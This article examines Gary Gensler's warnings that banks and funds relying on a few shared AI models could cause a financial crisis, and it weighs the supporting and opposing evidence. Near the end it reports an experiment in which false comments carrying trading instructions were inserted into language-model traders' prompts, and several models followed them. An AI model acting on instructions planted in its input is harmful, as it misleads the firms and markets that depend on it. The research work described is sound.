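# Gary Gensler's warning that reliance on a few AI models could cause a financial crisis

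## What Gensler said, from 2020 to 2026

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to January 2025, has argued since 2020 that artificial intelligence could set off a financial crisis. He warns that banks, funds and insurers may come to rely on the same few AI models and data suppliers. Many of them could then make the same decision at the same time, and an error in one model would spread across the market.

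Before he studied AI at MIT, Gensler worked at Goldman Sachs, served as Under Secretary of the Treasury for Domestic Finance in the Clinton administration, and under President Obama chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. In *On AI in Finance*, an interview with Michael Klein of the economics publication EconoFact, Gensler (2026) traced his interest in AI to his years at the CFTC, when he watched data analysis by high-frequency traders and hedge funds develop into machine learning. The economist Simon Johnson then invited him to MIT to work on cryptocurrency. Gensler agreed on condition that he could study technology and finance more broadly, including AI, and MIT announced his appointment in January 2018. He left for the SEC in 2021 and has since returned to MIT, where he teaches a course called "AI and Money".

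The SEC oversees the US capital markets, which Gensler valued at $110 trillion in early 2024. Its mission is to protect investors, help companies raise money, and keep markets fair, orderly and efficient. Its rules cover brokers and investment advisers but mostly don't cover the technology companies that build large AI models, and this gap became part of Gensler's argument.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system as a whole stops working properly. One possible cause is herding, in which many market participants make the same trade or decision at about the same time because they copy one another or follow the same signal. Gensler's argument is mainly about the shared signal. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *‘Deep learning’ foreshadows risks, says Gensler* reports that he has named subprime mortgages before 2008, certain dot-com stocks, and the savings and loan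 crisis of the 1980s as past cases of herding. A base model, or foundation model, is a large general AI model on which many firms build their own applications. A data aggregator is a company that collects data and supplies the same data to many firms. When many firms rely on the same or very similar models or data, and so share the same errors, the result is a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical plants.

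### The 2020 paper

Gensler made the argument in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (Gensler and Bailey, 2020). His co-author, Lily Bailey, was then his research assistant at MIT. Trading firms and lenders were already using deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, to find patterns in data. The paper described five ways that wide use of deep learning could make the financial system fragile.

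Gensler and Bailey presented the claim as a hypothesis. They wrote in the abstract that broad adoption "may over time increase uniformity, interconnectedness, and regulatory gaps", and that at "a mature stage of broad adoption" deep learning "may lead to financial system fragility". The abstract gives no year for that stage. The body of the paper uses the phrase "we hypothesize" for the same claim, in a sentence that the investment manager Angelo Calvello quotes and disputes in Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*.

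Gensler and Bailey were firmer by the end of the paper, where they wrote, "We conclude that deep learning is likely to increase systemic risks". Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) quoted that sentence. "Likely" is stronger than "may", but the sentence predicts only an increase in risk, not that a crisis is likely. It would be true if the yearly chance of a crisis rose from, say, four per cent to five. Gensler and Bailey also thought existing financial regulation was "likely to fall short" in dealing with the problem, because legislators and regulators had built it for an earlier generation of data analysis.

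### The speech and interviews of summer 2023

Gensler made the argument again as SEC chair on 17 July 2023, in *“Isaac Newton to AI” Remarks before the National Press Club*. He said that generative AI, which had arrived since the 2020 paper, made the problems described there more likely. His argument now centred on base models. He noted that companies were already building applications on these models, and that each application supplies the underlying model with more data as people use it. The model then improves and gains a further advantage over its rivals, so the market could end up with one or a few platforms.

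He still described the risk of a crisis cautiously. He said AI "could promote herding", because firms would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator", and that it "could encourage monocultures". He concluded that AI "may play a central role" in the "after-action reports" investigators write after a future crisis. He gave no date for such a crisis and did not estimate how much more likely AI would make one.

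He was less tentative about regulation. He argued that guidance on how firms should manage the risks of their models needed updating, but that updating it "will not be sufficient". Such guidance is mostly micro-prudential, meaning that it aims to keep individual firms sound. The danger he described required macro-prudential policy, which aims to keep the whole system stable.

Within three weeks he was speaking more strongly to journalists. On 3 August, Bloomberg ran an interview with him under the headline *Gensler Says AI Will Probably Spark Next Financial Meltdown* (preserved by Bloomberg Law, 2023). "Probably" is the headline writer's word. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* quotes him as saying in the interview that AI could cause "the crisis of 2032 or 2028".

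*SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. 'will be the center of future crises'* (Morris and Daniel, 2023) reported on 7 August that Gensler had told the New York Times he expected the United States to end up with two or three foundation models. He then predicted, "This technology will be the center of future crises, future financial crises." He attributed this to a "powerful set of economics around scale and networks". He did not qualify the prediction with "may", give a deadline, or make an exception for the case where regulators act. It is the strongest of his remarks from that summer to be quoted entirely in his own words.

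The years Gensler mentioned deserve less weight, because they were probably just examples. In another remark, which OODA Loop quotes, he saw "a risk" that "the crisis of 2027 or the crisis of 2034" would turn out to be embedded somewhere in predictive data analytics. He named 2027, 2028, 2032 and 2034 on different occasions and offered no calculation that would single out any of them.

### "Nearly unavoidable"

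The best-known version of Gensler's warning comes from his interview with the Financial Times, published on Sunday 15 October 2023. The Hill's *AI-caused financial crisis ‘nearly unavoidable’ without regulation* (2023) summarised his claim that a crisis caused by AI was "nearly unavoidable" in the next decade without further regulation. Repeating this as a plain prediction that AI will cause a crisis omits both the condition and the time limit.

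It is also hard to tell exactly what Gensler said. *Financial Stability and AI*, from the think tank American Action Forum, reproduces the newspaper's key sentence, in which only "nearly unavoidable" is in quotation marks. The condition ("without swift intervention"), the time limit of a decade and the verb "trigger" are the journalist's paraphrase, which may be faithful to what he said.

Later in the article, the newspaper uses the words "nearly unavoidable" once more, again in a paraphrase. It gives AI's "economics of networks" as the reason "it" is nearly unavoidable, but the sentence doesn't make clear what "it" is. Vice took "it" to mean the crisis. The word could also mean that everyone ends up relying on one model or one data supplier, which network economics would explain most directly. But Vice's reading is natural, because Gensler had given the New York Times much the same economics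 as his reason for expecting crises.

The longer direct quotations show that the newspaper reported Gensler's tone accurately. "I do think we will in the future have a financial crisis", he told the interviewer, and afterwards people would say "Aha!" and point to one data aggregator or one model that everybody had relied on. SiliconANGLE's *SEC chair Gary Gensler warns unregulated AI could lead to financial crisis* (2023) quotes him adding that it might be in the mortgage market or in some sector of the equity market. Financial crises recur with or without AI, so the more significant part of the prediction is that this one would be traced to shared reliance on a model or data aggregator. In July he had said that investigators might find AI at the centre of a crisis, but by October he thought they would.

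The Washington Times (2023) described Gensler as issuing such warnings while he sought support for the SEC's proposed AI rule of July 2023, which covered conflicts of interest at brokers and investment advisers. But he told the Financial Times that the proposal did not solve what he called the "horizontal" issue, that many institutions might rely on the same underlying model or data, when most regulation deals with institutions one at a time. By his own account, then, passing the rule would not have counted as the intervention needed to prevent a crisis. He regarded the matter as one for several regulators together.

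### The later speeches and the film "Her"

Two months after the interview, Gensler spoke to those regulators at the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the main US financial agencies, chaired by the Treasury secretary, watch for threats to the whole financial system. In the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), delivered on 14 December, he repeated his July wording almost line by line. He said AI "may heighten financial fragility", "could promote herding", and "may play a central role" in the reports on a future crisis. He noted that the agencies generally regulated particular entities or activities, and urged them to consider how far all of these might depend on a single model or data aggregator.

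Gensler did not say "nearly unavoidable" in these remarks, which is odd if the phrase was his considered estimate, because he was addressing the people best placed to intervene. A prepared text is usually a better guide than an interview to what an official will defend, and Gensler consistently used "may" in his prepared texts, both before and after October 2023.

The best-known image in Gensler's warnings comes from a February 2024 speech at Yale Law School, which the SEC published as *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*. In the 2013 film "Her", a man named Theodore falls in love with a virtual assistant, Samantha. One day he gets an error message instead of her, and when she returns he learns that she talks to 8,316 others. Gensler took that number from the film and asked his listeners to imagine 8,316 financial institutions relying on a base model or data source. "That's what we may face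 in finance", he said.

At Yale, Gensler was much more confident that a few companies would dominate AI than that AI would cause a crisis. He said the economy already had one leading search engine, one leading retail platform and three leading cloud providers, and "we're bound to see the same develop with AI". He expected that thousands of financial firms would probably build on a handful of base models. But he said only that AI "may" play a central role in a future crisis, which was his usual wording. He made the same confident prediction about concentration and hedged about its consequences in most of his prepared remarks.

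### The restatement of 2026

Gensler repeated the warning in the EconoFact interview, published on 3 May 2026. He told Klein that the United States and China would each "probably" have one or two dominant large language models, with many financial firms relying on them. When Klein asked how AI could lead to a meltdown like that of 2008, Gensler first described an outage, again referring to "Her". If OpenAI or Google went offline, he said, 8,316 "love-stricken" banks and insurers could be offline too. He then discussed herding, which could happen "if we're following one OpenAI model".

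Outages and herding are different risks, although the same film illustrates both. In an outage, many firms lose a service at once and cannot act, whereas in herding the service works and the firms all act alike. A second supplier on standby gives a bank some protection against an outage, but none against herding if that supplier's model gives the same advice. Gensler agreed when Klein suggested that separate models drawing on the same data might give the same advice.

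His forecast was less specific than the one in the Financial Times. He said that "some future financial crisis, maybe in the 2030s", would have such a model at its core, and this time he mentioned no condition about regulators.

He has since made a more urgent prediction about the price of AI investments. *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he told CNN in November 2026 that AI was "already a bubble" and that a downturn would start before the 2028 presidential election. *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that he expected the downturn to be on the scale of the dot-com crash and milder than 2008. The 2028 date does not apply to his warning about shared models, because investors who have overpaid for data centres could lose their money even if no bank had ever used a language model.

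Gensler's main worry has moved from deep learning in general to a few large language models, though he told Klein that most AI in finance is still of the earlier kind. The 2020 abstract gave no date for a crisis. In October 2023 he suggested the late 2020s or early 2030s, and later "maybe in the 2030s". He still describes the same mechanism, in which many firms follow one signal, and he told Klein that the paper he wrote with Bailey "still has relevance".

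## The case that shared models could cause a crisis

Gensler's warning rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Large AI models and financial databases cost so much to build, and improve so much with use, that only a few companies will supply them.
2. Thousands of banks, funds and insurers will build on those few models and databases.
3. Firms that receive the same signal will make the same mistakes, and the same trades, at about the same time.
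4. Borrowed money, crowded positions and a shortage of buyers will turn those trades into forced selling, which lowers prices and forces others to sell.

Evidence can support or undermine each claim separately. Gensler has talked mostly about concentration and herding, but forced selling would turn simultaneous losses for many investors into a crisis. Economists understood forced selling long before anyone worried about AI.

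### Few suppliers, many users

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, traces the concentration to three scarce inputs: computing power, skilled staff and data. A supplier pays most of a model's cost before it has any customers, so the supplier with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer. OpenAI reported that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which almost no asset manager could afford. The feedback from users' data that Gensler described adds to the leading suppliers' advantage.

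The supply of financial data has also become concentrated. Danielsson and Uthemann name S&P Global, Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) as the few large vendors left after a wave of mergers. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) calls the result "dual oligopolies", one in AI models and one in financial data. A bank could therefore choose an unusual model and still feed it the same data as other banks.

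Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to weaken this part of the argument. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts them only months behind the best closed models, but argues that their developers train them on much the same data. That answers the objection for blind spots that come from the data, but not for other things a common supplier controls, such as updates. A bank that runs its own copy decides when to change it, whereas a company that updates a hosted model can change the advice to all its customers on the same day.

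Smaller firms have the least choice. Gensler told a conference that "a smaller asset manager can't build the big models", according to Futurism's *Unheard-of Disaster*. Danielsson and Uthemann say that many institutions already prefer to outsource data-driven work, though they call their evidence anecdotal. Their main example is Aladdin, a risk-management system that the asset manager BlackRock provides to other firms. Danielsson expects the largest banks to pay for their own models while mid-sized banks buy standard ones. If he is right, the banks whose failure would do the most damage are also the ones best able to avoid sharing a model, which makes the second claim weaker than it would seem from the number of firms alone.

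### Five pathways to similar decisions

The first of the five pathways in the 2020 paper is data. Gensler and Bailey observed that whole industries settle on a few datasets. Vereckey cites their example of Google, whose Maps, Earth and Waze services dominate traffic data. Models built on the same data, they wrote, would probably make predictions that "proceed in lockstep". Their financial example, described by Axios, is Intercontinental Exchange, an exchange operator that came to dominate mortgage data by buying MERS, Ellie Mae and Simplifile. They also warned that newer kinds of data, such as smartphone location records, were too recent to cover a full financial cycle. Lenders who relied on such data could all have models trained on data that included no full downturn.

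The next pathway is model design. Firms that build their own models can still end up with similar ones, because few people know how to build them and those people have similar backgrounds. Gensler and Bailey described an "apprentice effect", in which people who trained together make similar choices. They also thought deep learning models might be unusually sensitive in ways that make rare, extreme events more common.

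Regulation could contribute in two ways. First, Gensler and Bailey expected lightly regulated start-ups to adopt deep learning faster than either large banks or small community lenders, which would move some activities to where supervisors have the least power. Second, requiring banks to be able to explain why a model refused a loan or sold a bond could make each bank easier to supervise but also make banks more alike. Only some kinds of model allow a clear explanation, so a bank that wants to avoid criticism will choose a kind that its supervisor has already accepted, and its competitors have the same reason to choose it. Universität Hamburg (2021), in a summary of the paper, describes this as a trade-off between explainability and the incentive towards uniformity. Axios adds that strict rules could also send firms to a small number of AI suppliers with spotless reputations.

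Algorithmic coordination can happen even when firms don't share a supplier. Trading models at different firms adjust to one another's orders and may settle on the same strategy without anyone having planned it. Gensler and Bailey feared that regulators would recognise this only after it had happened. They mentioned the hypothesis that herding among high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, helped to cause "flash crashes", in which prices collapse and often recover within minutes.

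In the last pathway, user interfaces, the herding occurs among customers rather than firms. Many banks and start-ups offer chatbots that give advice on investing, lending or insurance. If those chatbots run on the same standard software, customers of rival companies could get the same recommendation at the same time and all rush to buy or sell a whole class of assets.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe a sixth route, which may be the hardest to prevent because it arises when models work well. If there is one best way to measure a risk, capable models will tend to find it, and the firms that use them will hold the same beliefs about that risk. If there is also one best way to respond, the firms will take the same action. Buying from a different supplier would not help much, since a competent rival's model would reach the same answer.

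Supervisors could end up relying on the same models too. Danielsson argues that most public authorities cannot build anything as good as the best commercial models and will buy from the same companies as the banks they oversee. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model, as the exception. Supervisors are supposed to notice dangers that no single bank can see, but a supervisor using the banks' model would share its blind spots. If every bank's report agreed with the supervisor's own analysis, the agreement would look like confirmation even though it came from using the same model.

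Many firms that share a model will fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data, which could make their versions differ. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that the fine-tuned versions probably inherit the original's defects. This remains uncertain, and the third claim depends more on how large the effect is than on whether it exists.

### The comparison with credit rating agencies

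Gensler and Bailey draw a parallel with the reliance on three credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks had packaged home loans and other debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay investors from a pool of debts. Few buyers could examine the thousands of loans underneath, so they relied on grades from Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. A German bank and an American pension fund that had never dealt with each other could therefore hold the same mistaken opinion of the same kind of security. According to MIT's Sloan business school, the agencies also took too long to downgrade mortgage-backed and similar products as conditions worsened in 2007 and 2008.

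The parallel is good evidence that a few suppliers of opinion can mislead a very large market without sophisticated buyers noticing. Danielsson and Uthemann add that the banks had kept the most senior and most junior slices of these products, where risk models were poor. They write that this weakness was obvious afterwards but practically impossible to discover beforehand. There is little reason to expect a shared flaw in an AI model to be easier to find.

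A credit rating is a public grade, the same for everyone. A base model's answer depends on the question, the documents supplied with it and any fine-tuning, so two banks may get different advice about the same bond. Language models are therefore likely to produce less uniform judgments than the rating agencies did. But their reach could be broader, because ratings covered only debt, while one base model could be used in lending, share trading, insurance and customer advice at the same time.

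### Why a large number of firms does not help

Having thousands of participants should make a market safer, but only if their mistakes are largely independent. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. One fund values a bond too highly, another values it too low, and the average is close to the truth.

Suppose that N firms estimate the value of the same asset. Their errors are zero on average, and each firm's error has variance s², which is the average of the squared error. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' errors, so that r = 0 means there is no linear relation between them and r = 1 means that they move in lockstep. Then:

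Variance of the average error = (1 − r)s²/N + r·s²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second does not contain N, so adding firms does not reduce it. With s² = 1 and N = 100, the variance is 0.01 if errors are independent and 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 if r = 0.5. The typical size of the joint error, which is the square root of the variance, rises about sevenfold, from 0.10 to 0.71.

| Correlation between firms (r) | Variance of the average error of 100 firms | Typical joint error | Number of independent firms with the same variance |
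|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.33 | about 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.71 | about 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred firms are no more reliable than two independent ones. Going from 100 firms to 8,316, the number Gensler took from the film "Her", lowers the variance only from 0.505 to 0.50006. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook between any two firms, more than triples the typical joint error compared with no correlation. This is why people who would not be troubled by any one bank's use of AI worry about monoculture.

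The formula describes only errors of judgement, not their consequences. A joint error seven times larger does not make a crisis seven times more likely. If the firms have no debts and can wait, they may all overpay for a bond, lose money and carry on. The formula also gives each firm equal weight and keeps the correlation fixed, although in a panic firms may act alike for reasons unrelated to their models.

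*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a way to tell these causes apart. If shared models make firms alike, the gap between two AI-using institutions' returns should vary about as much in a crisis as in calm times, because their common errors come from training data and design, which a crisis does not change. The gap should vary more in a crisis if debt is the cause, since some institutions sell their holdings faster than others. For pairs of institutions that did not use AI, the paper estimates that this variance was 1.41 times as high in periods of stress as in calm ones. That fits the theory, but the older explanation based on debt also predicts it, so the figure alone cannot show that AI makes a difference.

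### From similar decisions to forced selling

Debt can force a fund to sell when prices fall instead of waiting. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of bonds with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 10 to 1, the most its lenders allow. If bond prices fall by 2 per cent, its assets are worth $98 million and its own money shrinks to $8 million. At 10 to 1 it can then hold only $80 million of bonds, so it must sell $18 million, nearly a fifth of what it owns.

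If the price falls another 2 per cent, the fund must sell a further $14.4 million, and so on. One such fund would do little harm in a large market. But if many funds hold the same bonds, even a small original error may force them all to sell at once, when the firms that would normally buy are selling too. Danielsson notes that when every institution sells, the price falls further than the news warrants.

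This can happen without AI. In October 1987, when the US stock market fell by more than a fifth in one day, many investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a program sells shares as prices fall in order to limit losses. Each program made sense on its own, but together they drove prices down and then sold more as prices fell. Danielsson and Uthemann call the algorithms the reason for the crash, while Danielsson, in later slides, says only that such trading "contributed" to it. They also cite the losses of quantitative funds in August 2007. Both cases support the last two claims in the chain, that similar programs can act alike and that their selling can cause more selling, but neither shows whether AI will leave the market with only a few models.

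### Speed and the advantage of selling first

Danielsson and Uthemann's main addition to the argument is that a firm's goal changes in a crisis. A bank tries to maximise its profit on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand, and on the remaining day it tries to survive. A model trained on ordinary days will have had few examples of that day to learn from, and Danielsson estimates that a typical developed country has a systemic crisis about one year in 43. He therefore expects AI to be least reliable in a crisis, when the most depends on it.

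In a period of market stress, a bank can either run, by selling assets and calling in loans, or stay, by keeping its positions and perhaps buying more. Running is the better choice only if a crisis follows, which depends largely on what the other banks do. Each bank therefore has to guess what the majority will do and, if it expects them to run, run before they do.

Danielsson's example is Archegos, an American investment firm that collapsed in 2021 owing money to several large banks. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura, the two slowest to sell, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion. People made those decisions, so the case isn't evidence of how AI behaves, but it does show how much a bank can save by selling quickly. A bank that wants its software to protect it will want it to sell quickly too.

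If several banks give their software that instruction, Danielsson thinks a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. The programs would not need to communicate, because when one bank's system withdrew money from a market, prices would move and the others would take that as a signal to withdraw too. Central banks still organise rescues at human speed. This could make a run more likely, because a program that predicts help will come too late has more reason to withdraw. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that halting trading, the usual remedy, would work against strategies that span several markets.

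Similar models could just as well lead every bank to stay in the market. Danielsson accepts this, and says that AI would then stabilise markets by absorbing a shock that might have frightened human traders. But he believes that a monoculture makes the bad outcome more likely. The better reason to agree with him is that a bank that sells needlessly loses some money, while one that stays too long may go bankrupt, so a cautious program will lean towards selling. For mild shocks, where bankruptcy is remote, shared models might well make markets calmer.

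### Hall's two trading agents

Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how similar models might come to dominate trading. In *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024), he imagines two trading programs built on neural networks. The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and buys it when the price is too low. The second, "Flo", tries to predict what other traders are about to do.

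Val improves the market at first, because it takes in more data than a person can and moves prices towards their proper level sooner. Its success leads investors to give it more money and drives out human traders who cannot keep up, which makes it more successful still. Hall saw this happen in trading on economic announcements, where he used to race other people to react and no sensible human now competes. Once the industry agrees on the best design for such a program, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different one.

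Hall thinks markets are stable partly because traders each understand only a little and misunderstand different things, so they are unlikely to fail together. As more money follows one strategy, its profits shrink, and firms borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, whose near-collapse in 1998 led the Federal Reserve to coordinate a rescue. His account connects the last two claims, because a strategy's success both makes traders more alike and leads them to borrow.

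Hall adds a danger specific to neural networks. Researchers found in 2014 that changes too slight for anyone to notice in the pixels of a panda photograph could make an image-recognition network label it a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asks whether a similarly tiny change in prices could switch a trading program from "buy" to "strong sell". If the market were full of copies of that program, all of them might make the same switch.

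Flo is more troubling because it might profit from instability. A program that earns most when markets are in turmoil could learn to make a shock worse, and its owners might see no sign of this on a normal day. A single large program of this kind could do damage even if everyone else in the market used a different one.

Hall called this a thought experiment about possible future uses, not a description of anything he saw in the market. His intuition was that traders would grow more similar, but he allowed that new AI models might at first make markets more diverse. According to the journalist Les Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Herding was among the risks it was watching.

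### Outages are a different danger

Gensler's film example combines herding with the loss of a shared service. The 2020 paper treats monoculture and the interconnectedness of the network as separate sources of systemic risk. Gensler and Bailey worried that a dominant data company could become a "single point of failure", a danger that does not depend on its customers making similar decisions. One bank might use a supplier's model to detect fraud, another to answer customers and a third to price bonds, and all three would be in difficulty if the model went offline. The variance formula does not apply to such a case, because the difficulty does not come from errors of judgement.

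Danielsson lists a trading outage among the harms that are usually not systemic, and he distinguishes dependence on a vendor from monoculture. Most failures of this kind are costly but pass. His discussion of cyber attacks explains why one might not pass if it happens during a panic. A missed payment is a technical problem on a calm day, but in a panic the bank waiting for it may conclude that the sender has run out of money and stop lending to it. An outage at that moment could also stop potential buyers from trading, leaving fewer of them to buy what others are forced to sell.

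## The case against, and what experiments with AI traders have found

Angelo Calvello, an investment manager, disputes the 2020 paper in an August 2024 column for Institutional Investor. He thinks deep learning makes firms less alike because each model depends on many decisions. A firm chooses its data and how to clean them, the type and size of the neural network, the training method, and how often to retrain. Calvello argues that two managers using the same kind of network on the same problem would still end up with different models.

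He sees the real monoculture in older quantitative investing, where managers feed much the same data into a few decades-old techniques, such as linear regression on a handful of factors. His example is August 2007, when quantitative share funds with similar positions lost money as they all sold at once to reduce their borrowing.

Calvello has a commercial interest. He co-founded Rosetta Analytics, which invests for institutions using deep reinforcement learning (programs that learn by trial and error), and he fears that Gensler's warnings will discourage firms from adopting such methods. His own example also counts against his argument, because the funds that lost money in 2007 were separate firms that made their own design choices and still ended up in similar positions. Calvello replies that neural networks are "idiosyncratic, self-learning, and adaptive" in a way the older models were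 not, but he bases this on his experience and gives no data.

His argument works best for firms that build their own models. A bank that rents a base model makes few of these decisions itself.

Gensler said in May 2026 that "80 or 90 percent" of AI use in finance was still machine learning and deep learning of the 2015 to 2020 kind, though he cited no source. If he is roughly right, large language models account for at most a fifth of current use, and an error in one of them could not yet spread to most of the AI in the financial system. The estimate doesn't weaken the argument of the 2020 paper, which was about deep learning in general. But it means his later warning about two or three base models is a forecast about what firms will adopt, which may be why he now places the crisis in the 2030s.

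The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected more to Gensler's forecast than to the mechanism he described. The day after the Financial Times interview appeared, it wrote that the prediction "seems a bit much" and suspected him of seeking more power for the SEC. It cited a review that found technology forecasts of more than a decade were hardly better than a coin flip. That is a fair reason to distrust "nearly unavoidable", though Gensler was forecasting only the coming decade. The think tank conceded much of the mechanism, writing that before 2008 everyone was using the "same model" of the housing market, which is close to Gensler's own account of how such crises happen.

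### Do AI traders act alike?

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether AI traders copy one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated a 2009 experiment with language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. An asset starts trading at 50 and turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the price, all earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. A white signal suggests the asset is worth 100, and a blue one suggests 0. A trader who buys on white and sells on blue is using private information, while one who buys on either signal because others have been buying is herding.

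Hansen and Lee ran several versions. In the simplest, everyone knows that the asset's value has changed, the price fully reflects earlier trades, and following the signal is always best. In another, the value changes only 15 per cent of the time. Traders who receive a signal know that it has changed, but the market maker who sets the price does not. The price therefore adjusts too slowly, and copying earlier traders can be profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) later gave the results for each model:

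| Trader | Followed both signals, value known to have changed (%) | Followed both signals, change uncertain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 45.7 | 50.9 |
| Average of four models | 61.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7 | 100 |
| Nova Pro | 38.3 | 89.5 |

Two of the models scored below the professionals in the simplest version, mostly because they often traded on one signal but not the other. But none of the four herded in either version, while the professionals did in about 5 or 6 per cent of decisions. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

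The models' explanations for their trades are less reassuring. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it chose to buy on white and sell on blue. It ignored the earlier trades. With those included, its estimate should have been 96 on white or 83 on blue, and buying was right either way. Copying would have been the better choice in about 37 per cent of the models' decisions in this version, but they never did it. They repeatedly made the same mistake without copying anyone, so a low rate of herding in this sense does not rule out a monoculture.

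The models traded differently from one another largely because the experimenters gave them different signals. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI in a real market, since almost everything available to it is public. If thousands of models read the same company reports and news, a model that relies on its own signal will trade the same way as the rest, even if it has no data on their trades. Economists call this "spurious herding", and it is the kind of herding Gensler mainly worries about. Hansen and Lee write that monoculture was not the focus of their study.

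Hansen and Lee's other tests suggest that the result depends on how people set up the models. In one test, they told the models when copying would be profitable. The models then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would have good reason to tune its model that way. In another test, red stood for good news and green for bad. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. If firms had all relied on Claude 3.5, they would have sold together on good news. A mixture of models would have limited the damage.

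Language models do copy others in other settings. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapted an experiment in which people chose songs after seeing how often others had downloaded them. When the models could see other agents' recommendations, their own moved further from their independent judgments than people's choices had. The shift was about nine times as large as people's under weak influence and four times as large under strong influence. The tasks differed, so the comparison with people is rough. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, moved less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level.

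Models that receive the same signal can behave alike without copying each other. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found that models agreed with analysts' ratings more often when given those ratings, and many then agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Firms that put the same ratings into their prompts could therefore get similar advice.

Experiments in which AI models trade with one another have produced mixed results on how closely they behave like human traders. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually kept prices near the asset's true value, with few of the bubbles that people produce, but ended up with portfolios that were more alike than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models shared human habits, such as expecting past price movements to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared 15 models and found a wide range of behaviour, which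 gives Calvello some support, but markets that mixed the models could still swing widely without any outside shock.

### When acting alike helps and when it harms

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar AI traders are and how their similarity affects prices. Andrew Lo of MIT, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier studied the August 2007 losses with Amir Khandani. The paper divides each trade into two parts. If an asset is worth $120 and sells for $100, some of a model's buying responds to the $20 gap and pushes the price towards $120. The rest responds to other things, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions, and averages out across the market only if it differs from model to model.

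The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were on general tests, the more closely their remaining trades moved together. Average capability and a shared provider together explained 47 to 58 per cent of the differences between pairs, depending on the test of capability. Sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28).

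A single model's remaining trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over more models could not bring this below 0.010. Under the variance formula from the case for Gensler's warning, that implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging any number of them would reduce variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

The finding about companies rests on few comparisons. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of those include only three same-company pairs, so the test could easily miss a real effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence about capability than 21 separate observations would. The result does show that models from different companies can be substantially correlated.

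Ross and colleagues then built a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model, and did this separately for three models. As long as the models received sound information about the asset's value, prices followed that value more closely with every increase in the models' share of the market, because the copies were all making the same correct judgment.

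The outcome reversed when the researchers gave every model eight false comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When AI models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times what random traders alone produced. With neutral comments, every trade the models made pushed the price in the right direction. With the false ones, that share fell to 68 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent, worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

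This result is the clearest experimental support for Gensler's third claim, that firms receiving the same signal will make the same mistakes. But the test was harsh. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the models may have failed partly because they followed text in the prompt, not because they shared a flaw in judgement. Real commentators also wouldn't usually be unanimous for so long.

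### Would more suppliers help?

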